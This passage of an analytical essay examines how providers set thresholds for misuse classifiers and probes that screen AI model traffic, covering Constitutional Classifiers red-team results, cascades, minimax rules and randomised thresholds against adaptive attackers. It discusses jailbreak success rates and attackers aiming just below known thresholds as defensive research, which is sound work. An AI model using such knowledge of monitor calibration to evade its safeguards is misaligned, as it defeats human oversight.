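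When misuse is rare, a limit of 5,000 flags is almost the same as an FPR cap of 0.05%. The two rules differ when traffic changes. If traffic doubles, a provider with an FPR cap keeps its threshold and gets twice as many flags, whereas a provider with a flag limit has to raise its threshold.

A surge in misuse causes a worse problem. Suppose harmful exchanges rise from 100 a day to 10,000. T1 then produces about 7,000 flags. If reviewers read 5,000 of them at random, they find about 36% of the misuse, compared with 61% before the surge. A provider with an FPR cap would leave its threshold alone, and a cost minimiser with R at 1,000 would lower it to T5. A fixed workload instead pushes the threshold up, which is the wrong direction when misuse is most common. A provider that depends on human review therefore needs spare capacity or an automatic block to fall back on.

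### Why the best point under a cap lies on the hull

On the ROC plot, a cap on the false positive rate is a vertical line, and the provider may use any operating point on the line or to its left. The highest TPR within the cap is where the hull meets the line, because the hull never falls from left to right and no available operating point lies above it. A workload limit is a line that slopes steeply down to the right, and the same reasoning applies.

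If the line meets the hull at a vertex, the provider uses that vertex's threshold. Otherwise it has to mix the thresholds of the two neighboring vertices. With a false positive cap of 0.3%, the invented provider would use T3 for half its exchanges and T4 for the other half, which gives a TPR of 84%.

Kramár and colleagues note that fixed thresholds are easier to implement and debug than randomised ones, and that randomness may be undesirable in a defence against misuse. A provider that rules out mixing can use the best single threshold under its cap, such as T2 when the cap is 0.05%.

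Provost and Fawcett also warn that two or more limits together may exclude every point on the hull while still allowing some points below it. The provider then has to search those points directly.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented use of a false-positive cap on a deployed language model. They screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a set of written rules, or "constitution".

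Without a tight cap, a system can refuse too much traffic to be practical. Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in their prototype, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Red teamers, people invited to look for ways round the safeguards, spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a field.

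For an improved version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, the team applied the Neyman–Pearson rule to the system as a whole. One classifier screened prompts and another screened responses, each with its own threshold. The team tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits:

- On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the FPR could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over that of the unguarded model.
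- On single-turn WildChat queries, the FPR could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the FPR could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

The guarded model then blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not in the training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

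The team also applied its improved methods to the prototype's original rules. Refusals fell from about 44% of traffic to about 1.74%, and fewer of the red teamers' recorded attacks succeeded. The red teamers could not adapt their attacks to this version, so the comparison somewhat overstates its robustness. Even so, most of the drop in false refusals probably came from a better ROC curve, since raising the prototype's threshold would have let more attacks through.

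A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first was their own version of the previous generation, with separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The second used a single exchange classifier for both. They set the thresholds of these two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. The third was a cascade, in which a small classifier screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier. They set the larger classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone.

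The fourth system, built for production, replaces the small classifier with a probe, which monitors every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team measured the 5.5% escalation rate and 0.05% refusal rate by running this system in shadow mode for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring live exchanges without acting on the scores.

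| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

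A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. Even at the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time, and at the exchange classifier's rate, almost half the time. The team also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions before testing the last two systems. The more than fortyfold reduction in computing compared with the exchange classifier is much better established than the gain in robustness.

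### Why a stage that only escalates can flag more

The production system's probe flags about 110 times as much traffic as the system refuses. This is acceptable because a flag from the probe leads only to a second look. In a simple cascade, which blocks an item only if both stages flag it, the rates multiply:

system FPR = screening FPR × share of its false alarms that the second stage confirms

system TPR = screening TPR × share of its catches that the second stage confirms

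The second stage receives only the traffic that the screening stage flags, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch misuse that the screening stage missed. The screening threshold should therefore be low enough to let very little misuse past. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their two-stage cascade. They set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go to the larger classifier.

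If the hypothetical provider used T5 for screening, it would send about 200,000 legitimate exchanges and 95 harmful ones to the second classifier each day. Suppose that classifier clears 99.5% of the legitimate exchanges and confirms 90% of the harmful ones. The provider would then block about 1,000 legitimate exchanges and catch 85 or 86 harmful ones, compared with 10,000 blocked and 80 caught with T3 alone. This gain depends on the second classifier performing that well on exchanges that already look suspicious, which is harder than doing so on ordinary traffic.

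The other limit on the screening threshold is computing. The small classifier in the two-stage cascade uses about a third as much computing as the larger one. Running the small one on everything and the larger one on 10% of traffic takes about 43% as much computing as running the larger one on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's total. A probe adds almost no computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made. With a probe as the first stage, nearly all the added computing goes to the escalated exchanges, so a provider can set the probe's threshold by deciding how much second-stage computing it is willing to do.

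Unlike a simple cascade, the production system still uses the probe's score after escalation. In tests on red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier added more information than combining two classifiers. Almost any weighting near half and half worked about equally well.

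### What the refusal rates measure

The three systems with a stated calibration refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, all below the 0.1% refusal rate the team set on WildChat. Live traffic differs from WildChat, and in the two-stage cascade the small classifier also had to flag an exchange before the larger one could refuse it. If Anthropic would accept 0.1% in production, it could lower these thresholds and catch more misuse.

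Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, between two figures that measure different things. The 0.38% is how much classifiers for chemical weapons increased refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the production system flagged in a month. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation refused 0.073%, and the drop from that to 0.05% is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the production system does.

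A refusal rate also counts correct refusals. Anthropic's summary presents the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. If 1 query in 100,000 sought help with a weapon and the system caught every one, correct refusals would make up only 2% of the total. At 1 in 5,000, they would make up 40%, and the FPR would be about 0.03%. For any classifier that does better than chance, the FPR is lower than the refusal rate, so capping the refusal rate is a cautious way to protect users. But a team that kept adjusting its threshold to hold the refusal rate steady on live traffic would, like a team with a fixed number of reviewers, let more misuse through during a surge. Calibrating the threshold on a fixed collection such as WildChat avoids this.

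An overall cap also allows false positives to concentrate in one group of users. If chemistry questions make up 1% of legitimate traffic and all the false positives fall on them, a system can meet a 0.1% cap while refusing 10% of those questions. Real classifiers show some of this pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues used for most of their experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. A provider can set a separate cap for each kind of traffic it worries about, much as Sharma and colleagues did with OR-Bench.

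### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (2025) describes the reverse rule, which sets a minimum TPR instead of a maximum FPR. A fast classifier flags content about biology for a reasoning model, which checks whether it is safe to show. OpenAI chose a threshold at which the fast classifier caught at least 95% of biology content in data that resembled production traffic. In testing, it caught 96% with a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of the content it flagged was not about biology.

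That is a reasonable result for a stage that only escalates. A floor is also practical here because biology is a common topic and OpenAI can gather plenty of examples. A 95% floor for real attempts to build a weapon would be based on far fewer, and perhaps untypical, examples. On a deliberately difficult set of prompts, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content with a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI said it had prioritized catching dangerous content over precision and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

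In the running example, a floor of 95% leads to T5, which suits escalation much better than blocking.

According to OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, when the company assesses an account as higher risk, it makes the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitors more context. The stricter refusals come from the model's training, not a classifier's threshold, but the same reasoning applies to thresholds. If 1 exchange in 1,000 from some group of accounts were harmful, the invented provider's best threshold with R at 1,000 would be T5 for that group and still T3 for everyone else. Under one FPR cap for all accounts, the provider would ignore what it knew about the group.

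Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind sometimes measured their probes against hard FPR caps, but found the results confusing because they changed in jumps. For example, their validation data had 8,283 ordinary short prompts, so under a cap of 0.1%, a probe with eight false positives on those prompts would pass and one with nine would fail, even if the second caught far more attacks. The team preferred a weighted error, which changes only slightly when a probe makes one more mistake.

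Earlier in the project, the team had used a different rule for an automated search over probe designs. It minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 4 on missed attacks. A probe that scores 0.4 has an FPR of at most 0.2% on ordinary traffic and misses at most 10% of attacks. Lowering the score therefore lowers the cap on false positives and raises the minimum share of attacks caught.

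### The price a cap implies

A cost minimiser can reply that a provider with a cap has priced a miss anyway, without saying so. With a budget of 0.1%, the invented provider stops at T3, which has the lowest expected cost only if R is between 267 and 5,000. These limits come from the slopes of the edges on either side of T3, by rearranging the iso-performance formula:

implied R = (1 − base rate) ÷ (base rate × slope)

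The base rate is part of this formula, so the implied R changes whenever misuse becomes more or less common. If harmful exchanges fall from 100 a day to 10, the same 0.1% cap implies an R between 2,667 and 50,000. If they rise to 1,000 a day, it implies an R between about 27 and 500. In both cases, the threshold now makes sense only if the provider has changed its view of how bad a miss is, which it has not. The provider can use the cap to set a threshold without knowing the base rate, but it needs some idea of both R and the base rate to tell whether the threshold is a good one.

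A provider that treats the cap as a target can also incur a higher cost than necessary. With a cap of 0.3%, the rule is to mix T3 and T4 equally. If R is 1,000, the mixture costs 46,000 units a day, compared with 30,000 for T3 alone, because the provider flags 20,000 more legitimate exchanges to catch four more harmful ones. The mixture ties for the lowest cost only when R is 5,000, the break-even value for the edge between T3 and T4. If R is higher, T4 alone is better, but its false positive rate exceeds the cap.

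Anthropic's figures allow a similar rough calculation. If 1 query in a million sought help with a weapon, and the production system caught all of them, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean about 500 legitimate queries refused for every harmful one caught. Running the system would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 500 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, which few people would dispute for a real step towards a weapon. Whether the threshold should be lower depends on the slope of the ROC curve at that point, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report the curve. If a miss is millions of times as bad as a refusal, a cap near 0.1% could well be too strict. Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5 fits that view much better than a low cap on false positives.

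How the cap was chosen also matters. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat queries, and a year later Cunningham and colleagues set their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Users' tolerance for false positives probably did not fall fiftyfold in that time, but the classifiers improved, so the caps seem to have depended on what was achievable at least as much as on what users would tolerate.

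These objections weaken the claim that a cap avoids judgements about cost, but a cap is still useful in practice. The range of R for which T3 has the lowest expected cost spans a factor of almost 19, so a rough cap and a rough cost estimate will often lead to the same threshold. A provider can also use both, by choosing the threshold with the lowest expected cost among those that meet the cap. With a cap of 0.3% and an R of 1,000, it would stay at T3 and leave two-thirds of the cap unused.

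## Guarding against the worst case when costs or base rates are uncertain

A false positive budget limits the harm to legitimate users but not the harm from missed misuse. If misuse is ten times as common as the invented provider believed, T3 misses 200 harmful exchanges a day instead of 20. Even if the provider has no idea how likely that is, it can list the base rates it considers possible and pick the threshold with the best worst-case performance across them.

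Under minimax cost, the provider finds each threshold's highest expected cost over the possible base rates and picks the threshold with the lowest such maximum. Under minimax regret, the provider does the same with regret, which is a threshold's expected cost minus the lowest expected cost of any available threshold at the same base rate.

Neither minimax cost nor minimax regret requires the provider to assign probabilities to base rates. Minimax cost suits a provider that needs an upper limit on its expected cost, which holds as long as the base rate stays within the range. The argument for minimax regret is that much of the cost at a high base rate is unavoidable with the provider's classifier, so that cost does not help the provider choose a threshold. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) favours regret for decisions such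 as whether to treat a patient at risk of cancer, because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best possible whatever the facts turn out to be.

### When any base rate is possible

Suppose R is 1,000 and the provider rules nothing out, so that anything from none to all of its traffic could be harmful. If every exchange is legitimate, the cost per exchange equals the FPR. If every exchange is harmful, it equals R × (1 − TPR). Lowering the threshold raises one and reduces the other, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

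**FPR = R × (1 − TPR)**

T5 is far from satisfying the equation. Its FPR is 0.02, but it would cost 50 units per exchange if all the traffic were harmful. To satisfy the equation, the provider has to flag a random 98% of exchanges regardless of their score and apply T5 to the rest. This flags about 98% of legitimate traffic and costs about 9.8 million units a day, compared with 30,000 for T3 at the base rate of 1 in 100,000.

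The result is so extreme because a minimax rule is the best choice for the least favourable base rate, a classical finding that *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) restates. Here that rate is about 1 in 52, nearly 2,000 times the base rate in the running example.

Minimizing the maximum regret instead of the maximum cost gives the same threshold. Flagging nothing costs zero when there is no misuse, and flagging everything costs zero when everything is misuse, so a threshold's regret at these two extremes equals its cost. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, show that the two rules always coincide over the full range of base rates if all correct decisions cost the same.

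### A bounded range of base rates

The rules become usable, and start to disagree, once the provider sets limits. Suppose it is confident that the base rate lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, which means between 10 and 1,000 harmful exchanges a day. With R still at 1,000, the daily figures are:

| Threshold | Cost at 10 harmful | Cost at 1,000 harmful | Regret at 10 harmful | Regret at 1,000 harmful |
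|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 830,000 |
| T1 | 7,000 | 502,000 | 0 | 332,000 |
| T2 | 9,200 | 425,000 | 2,200 | 255,000 |
| T3 | 12,000 | 210,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| T4 | 51,200 | 170,000 | 44,200 | 0 |
| T5 | 200,500 | 250,000 | 193,500 | 80,000 |

Minimax cost selects T4, whose worst cost is 170,000. Minimax regret selects T3, whose worst regret is 40,000, against 44,200 for T4. T3's regret is highest when misuse is common and T4's when misuse is rare, so mixing the two lowers the worst regret. If the provider uses T4 for 44% of exchanges and T3 for the rest, its regret is about 22,300 at both ends of the range.

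Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe the same device but did not need it in their own simulations. The running example needs it because there is no threshold between T3 and T4. A real classifier with thousands of thresholds would probably have one that did nearly as well without randomness.

### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, developed a plot on which these comparisons are easy to see. In its simplest form, it works like the earlier plot of cost against R, with a straight line for each operating point, except that R is fixed and the horizontal axis shows how common misuse is. If h is the number of harmful exchanges a day, the lines for three of the provider's thresholds are:

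- T1: 500h + 2,000
- T3: 200h + 10,000
- T4: 120h + 50,000

The lower envelope follows whichever line is lowest at each point, and a threshold's regret is the vertical gap between its line and this envelope. Each vertex of the ROC convex hull supplies one stretch of the envelope, and each edge of the hull corresponds to a corner where two lines cross. T1 and T3 cross at about 27 harmful exchanges a day, and T3 and T4 cross at 500.

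The plot also shows why the table above needed only the two ends of the range. The envelope gets less steep from left to right, so the gap between it and any straight line is widest at one end of the range. Drummond and Holte showed in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* (2000) that a mixture of two neighbouring classifiers is a line through the point where their lines cross. Changing the proportions of T3 and T4 tilts the line around that point, and at 44% the gaps at the two ends are equal.

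The full version of the plot combines R and the base rate into one number, x, and expresses cost as a fraction of what the provider would lose by getting every item wrong:

x = (base rate × R) ÷ (base rate × R + 1 − base rate)

cost as a fraction of the maximum = FPR × (1 − x) + (1 − TPR) × x

Each line then runs from the FPR at the left edge to the share of misuse missed at the right edge. A team can use the plot to compare classifiers before it knows the costs. But the maximum cost changes along the axis, and Drummond and Holte warn that the plot does not show absolute costs. A provider should therefore calculate its worst regret in fixed units, as in the table, rather than read it off the normalised plot.

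The plot shows when a classifier is worse than none. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced some published experiments on a sonar dataset and found that the decision trees did no better than always giving the same answer at cost ratios of 5 and 10, both of which the original experiments had included. In the running example, T5's line is above the line for "flag nothing" when there are fewer than about 211 harmful exchanges a day.

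However, the envelope can overstate a classifier's performance. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) points out that it assumes someone picks the best threshold for every set of conditions, which may not be possible in deployment. A provider that must commit to one threshold should instead compare classifiers by the single cost line each one produces at its chosen threshold.

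### How much depends on the range

Under minimax cost, only the top of the range matters. Every threshold short of flagging everything costs more as misuse becomes more common, so the provider is in effect assuming the highest base rate it considers possible and minimising expected cost. Minimax regret also takes account of the bottom of the range, but the top still has a large influence:

| Highest base rate considered (lowest: 1 in a million) | Minimax cost selects | Minimax regret selects |
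|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | T3 | T3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | T4 | T3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | T5 | T5 |
| No limit | Flag everything | Flag everything |

The choice of T3 in the second row is also sensitive to small changes in the range. If the top of the range rises from 1,000 harmful exchanges a day to 1,053, minimax regret selects T4 instead. The provider is unlikely to estimate its range to within 5%, whatever method it uses. Under these rules, the provider doesn't have to assign probabilities, but it still has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to consider, and that decision largely determines the threshold.

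If the provider instead knew that the base rate was 1 in 100,000 but thought R could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the table of costs and regrets would be practically unchanged. However, *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) calls the symmetry between base rates and costs deceptive. The shares of harmful and legitimate items must add up to one, but the costs of the two errors need not have a fixed sum, so results about base rates do not automatically apply to costs.

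In the running example, the table uses one false positive as its unit, which treats the harm of a false positive as fixed and the harm of a miss as uncertain. If the provider instead treats the harm of a miss as fixed, the worst regrets are equivalent to 33 misses a day for T1, 25.5 for T2, 50 for T3 and 442 for T4. Minimax regret then selects T2, which never has the lowest total harm at any R, because its regret is tolerable at both extremes. Mixing T1 and T3 would lower the worst regret further, to 21 misses a day. A provider that is unsure of R therefore needs to decide which of the two harms it is unsure about.

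### A robust evaluation of an intrusion detector

A detector's error rates may also be worse in use than in testing. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied minimax cost to this wider problem. They imagine an intruder who can do three things, within limits that the evaluator sets:

- choose any base rate in an interval around the estimate
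- make a share of attacks, up to β, undetectable
- make a share of legitimate events, up to α, set off false alarms.

This intruder represents the average behaviour of many attackers under the worst circumstances for the defender, not one person with particular aims. The evaluator adjusts every point on the ROC curve:

worst-case TPR = TPR × (1 − β)

worst-case FPR = α + FPR × (1 − α)

The evaluator then picks the point on the adjusted curve with the lowest expected cost at the worst base rate, which Cárdenas and colleagues say is usually the highest one in the interval. If the interval is very wide, the best choice may be a random mixture of two operating points. In one of their examples, a monitor with an FPR of 0.5 and a TPR of 0.75 watches for network nodes that fail to forward data. Both errors are equally bad, and the nodes can misbehave as often as they like. Someone who always trusts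 the monitor could be wrong half the time. Ignoring a random fifth of its alarms makes the error rate 40% however often the nodes misbehave, which improves the worst case but is worse than the monitor's 25% error rate when every node misbehaves.

Their main test used logs from the same 1998 DARPA evaluation that Ulvila and Gaffney drew on. The detector simply flagged any program execution with a buffer longer than a set limit. The two-week test period had 13 attacks among 81,108 executions. A miss cost 850 and a false alarm 100, so R was 8.5. For the worst case, the team assumed that up to 10% of attacks would become undetectable, that up to 1 in 10,000 legitimate executions would set off a new false alarm, and that the base rate would be no higher than in the test.

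| | Limit of 399 | Limit of 773 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught in the test | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| FPR in the test | 0.0283% | 0 |
| Expected cost per execution in the test | 0.0283 | 0.0314 |
| Expected cost in the assumed worst case | 0.0520 | 0.0519 |
| Expected cost in three other weeks | 0.0693 | 0.0273 |

(The figures of 0.0314 and 0.0520 follow from the published rates and costs.)

The limit of 399 does better under a standard evaluation, and 773 does better under the robust evaluation. On three earlier weeks of data, used as a substitute for live operation, 773 cost less than half as much as 399.

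This experiment is weaker support for worst-case reasoning than it looks. The two limits have almost identical worst-case costs, and 399 would have had the lower one if the team had assumed that 9% of attacks would become undetectable instead of 10%. The team had also prepared for frequent attacks, but the base rate in the three other weeks was less than half that of the test period and well below the interval they had assumed. They would have chosen 773 from the original test results, without imagining an intruder, if they had minimised expected cost using the correct base rate. The experiment does show how badly a threshold chosen under test conditions can do elsewhere, since the cost of using 399 more than doubled even though there were fewer attacks to miss.

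### The objection that minimax rules block too much

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues themselves describe minimax cost as pessimistic. In their example, a company planning a marketing campaign could end up acting as if it had no potential customers.

*Optimal threshold estimation for binary classifiers using game theory* (Sanchez, 2016), a proposal from biology, treats classification as a game against nature and recommends the threshold at which TPR equals 1 − FPR. On the invented provider's hull, this threshold would flag about 485,000 legitimate exchanges a day. One of the paper's reviewers, Pieter Meysman, raised the same objection, that nature is not a conscious agent and will not choose the base rate that suits the classifier least, so the threshold may be a poor one in every other case. He also noted that the derivation appears to assume that both errors cost the same. People who misuse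 AI do make choices, but rarely to maximise a provider's expected cost.

In the running example, choosing T4 as a precaution costs 32,000 units a day more than choosing T3 if the base rate is 1 in 100,000, because T4 flags 40,000 more legitimate exchanges to catch eight more harmful ones. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, T4 costs 40,000 units a day less. If these were the only two possibilities, T4 would be worth choosing only if the higher base rate were at least 44% likely.

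Defenders of worst-case rules have two replies. The first is to use regret, which also counts blocking too much as a mistake and selects T3 here. The second is to narrow the range. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues extend their method to bounded intervals, and *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* does the same for minimax cost. Dominitz and Manski studied decision rules based on wrongly specified models of risk. Maximum regret was often large when they allowed any pattern of risk. It was often close to zero when they made only the modest assumption that risk never falls as a patient's risk factor rises, provided they also chose the treatment threshold well. For a harm classifier, the equivalent assumption is that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm.

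Narrowing the range matters more than using regret, because an extreme possibility can still determine the threshold under minimax regret. In the earlier case, R was almost certainly 1,000 but had a 1% chance of being a million. Minimising expected cost led to T4, whereas minimax cost and minimax regret both lead to T5. They would do so even if the chance were one in a billion, because neither rule uses the probability.

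Minimax regret can also switch from one existing threshold to another when a new one is added, a flaw that minimax cost does not have. Suppose the provider gains a threshold with an FPR of 0.008 and a TPR of 0.92, and its range again runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The new threshold would be the best one at the top of the range, so T3's worst regret rises from 40,000 to 50,000, while T4's stays at 44,200. The new threshold's own worst regret is 73,800, so the choice switches from T3 to T4 even though the provider does not use the new threshold. Under minimax cost, a new threshold is either chosen or leaves the choice unchanged.

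A provider willing to give rough weights to the possibilities can average over the range instead. Flores, Schiff and colleagues do this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) to compare classifiers when users are unsure of the cost ratio. They average only over ratios that experts consider plausible, because medical statisticians had complained that the usual scores give weight to ratios no clinician would accept.

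The choice between T3 and T4 also depends on how the provider weights the possible base rates. If it treats every base rate between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 as equally likely, the average is 505 harmful exchanges a day, and T4 has a slightly lower expected loss than T3 (110,600 units against 111,000). If it treats each tenfold step as equally likely, the average is about 215, and T3 has the lower expected loss (53,000 against 75,800). The second weighting is probably closer to what people mean when they say they don't know the order of magnitude.

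## Setting thresholds against attackers who respond to them

Some people who misuse AI decide whether to try, and how, based on what they expect to get away with. The threshold therefore affects both the number of attacks and their strength, so the base rate depends partly on the provider's choice. Minimising expected cost, capping false positives and guarding against the worst case all treat the base rate as independent of the threshold.

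Suppose the invented provider runs T3 with R at 1,000. T3 stops four attempts in five, so most attackers give up and only 10 harmful exchanges a day remain. T3 costs 12,000 units a day. If the provider assumes that misuse will stay at 10 exchanges a day, it will switch to T1, expecting a cost of 7,000. But half of all attempts succeed at T1, so the attackers come back, misuse returns to 100 exchanges a day and the cost rises to 52,000. The provider goes back to T3, misuse falls, and the cycle starts again.

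The same mistake can make a provider block too much. If T1 attracts 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, the cost formula selects T4. But if T3 would have been enough to cut that number to 10, the provider incurs a cost of 51,200 a day with T4 instead of 12,000 with T3.

### When ignoring the attacker's response is costly

*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compares two ways to configure fraud detectors. Decision theory takes the probability of fraud as given, while in game theory each side allows for what the other will do. Under most circumstances, firms had lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

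In their model, a firm chooses an operating point and decides how often to investigate the users its software flags. A user gains a benefit from fraud and pays a penalty if caught. If the firm investigates every flag and nothing else, fraud stops paying when:

**TPR = benefit ÷ penalty**

For instance, a fraud worth 4 with a penalty of 5 is no longer profitable at a TPR of 0.8, which is T3 in the running example. T1 and T2 would not deter this user, and T4 and T5 would add false positives without deterring him further. Real attackers vary in their benefits and penalties, so lowering the threshold would normally deter them a few at a time.

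Decision theory did as well as game theory or better in one situation, when the firm and the user choose at the same time and the two methods recommend similar settings. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan also admit that game theory needs each user's payoffs, which are difficult to estimate. Decision theory needs only the probability of fraud, which they consider easier to obtain.

A provider may also correct itself with experience. *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) compares the two approaches for deciding how much a firm should spend on security. It finds that the gap between them shrinks over time if the firm estimates hackers' future effort from their past effort. How the firm learns determines how fast the gap shrinks and how much the firm loses in the meantime. The provider that switches back and forth between T1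 and T3 learns badly, because it looks only at the latest count and forgets which threshold produced it.

### Deterrence

Under ordinary cost minimisation, a detector with a low TPR can still be useful if it raises few false alarms. In the model in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, however, a detector benefits a firm only if its TPR is above a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. The firm benefits because the detector deters hackers. Below the critical value, the detector "sustains" them instead and leaves the firm worse off.

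Partial deterrence can look like failure. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a defender that pays to find weaknesses in an AI system before attackers do, and to repair the system faster after a break-in. The attacker sees these investments and then decides how much effort to put into searching. Attacking stops being worthwhile when:

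rate of discovery × rate of repair ≥ attacker's gain × search productivity ÷ cost of effort

Below that level, better defence can at first make attackers try harder, because they have to race the defender to the weakness. With the repair rate fixed, their formulas give these results:

| Discovery rate, as a share of the rate that deters completely | Attacker's effort (relative) | Chance of a break-in |
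|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16 | 80% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 64% | 0.16 | 20% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The model has no classifier threshold, but the warning probably applies to classifiers too. A provider that lowers its threshold and then sees more attempts should not conclude that the change backfired, since fewer of those attempts may succeed. Majumdar and Chavan also show that complete deterrence can cost more than the losses it prevents, in which case the defender is better off accepting some attacks.

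### Choosing the threshold at random

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold can aim to score just below it. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) propose that the defender choose its threshold at random from several. Their example is an attacker guessing passwords to break into a server. Guessing faster makes success more likely but also looks more suspicious.

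In this model, the defender picks a threshold, and the attacker either stays away and receives nothing or picks the strongest attack that would escape some threshold. If the attack escapes the threshold in use, the attacker receives a reward that grows with the attack's strength. Otherwise, the attacker is penalized. The defender incurs a loss for false positives and for every attack that gets through, including those of "background" attackers, who behave the same way whatever the threshold.

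Lisý and colleagues solve the game for both a Nash and a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the defender and the attacker choose without seeing each other's choice, and neither could do better by changing only their own plan. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a plan first, and the attacker responds knowing how often the defender uses each threshold but not which one he will face.

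A case with two thresholds shows why randomness helps. A strong attack pays 10 but gets past only the high threshold. A weak attack pays 5 and always gets through. Detection costs the attacker 2. If the defender uses the low threshold for a share q of the time, the strong attack is worth on average:

10 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 10 − 12q

This falls to 5, the value of the weak attack, when q is 5/12. Above 5/12, the attacker prefers the weak attack. At exactly 5/12 he is indifferent, and is assumed to pick whichever attack is better for the defender.

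Suppose a successful attack harms the defender by as much as the attacker gains, and always using the low threshold adds 6 in harm from false positives for each attack. If the defender always uses the high threshold, the attacker sends the strong attack and the defender loses 10. If the defender always uses the low threshold, the loss is 5 + 6 = 11. Using the low threshold 5/12 of the time reduces the loss to 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, because using it part of the time is enough to make the attacker switch to the weaker attack.

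This plan works only if the defender can commit to it. Once the defender expects only weak attacks, it is tempted to reduce its loss by 2.5 by always using the high threshold, and an attacker who suspects this will go back to strong attacks. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender still uses the low threshold 5/12 of the time, but the attacker sends the strong attack 60% of the time and the defender's loss rises to 8.

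### The results for intrusion detectors

Lisý and colleagues applied the model to ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. They gave the FPR a weight of 15, set the detection penalty at 2 and the largest reward at 10, and assumed equal numbers of background attackers and attackers who respond.

For the password-cracking detector, the Stackelberg plan used, 54% of the time, the high threshold best suited to background attackers. It used lower thresholds the rest of the time, including one with an FPR just below 0.8 for 13.5% of the time. Attackers who responded to the plan used less than half the attack strength they would have used against the best single threshold.

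Across 34 further ROC curves, the Stackelberg plans reduced cost by 5% to 20% compared with the best single threshold, averaging 15%. The Nash plans reduced it by 0.5% to 14%, averaging 9%. For the two detectors examined most closely, choosing a single threshold with attackers in mind was only slightly better than ignoring them, so most of the gain came from randomising.

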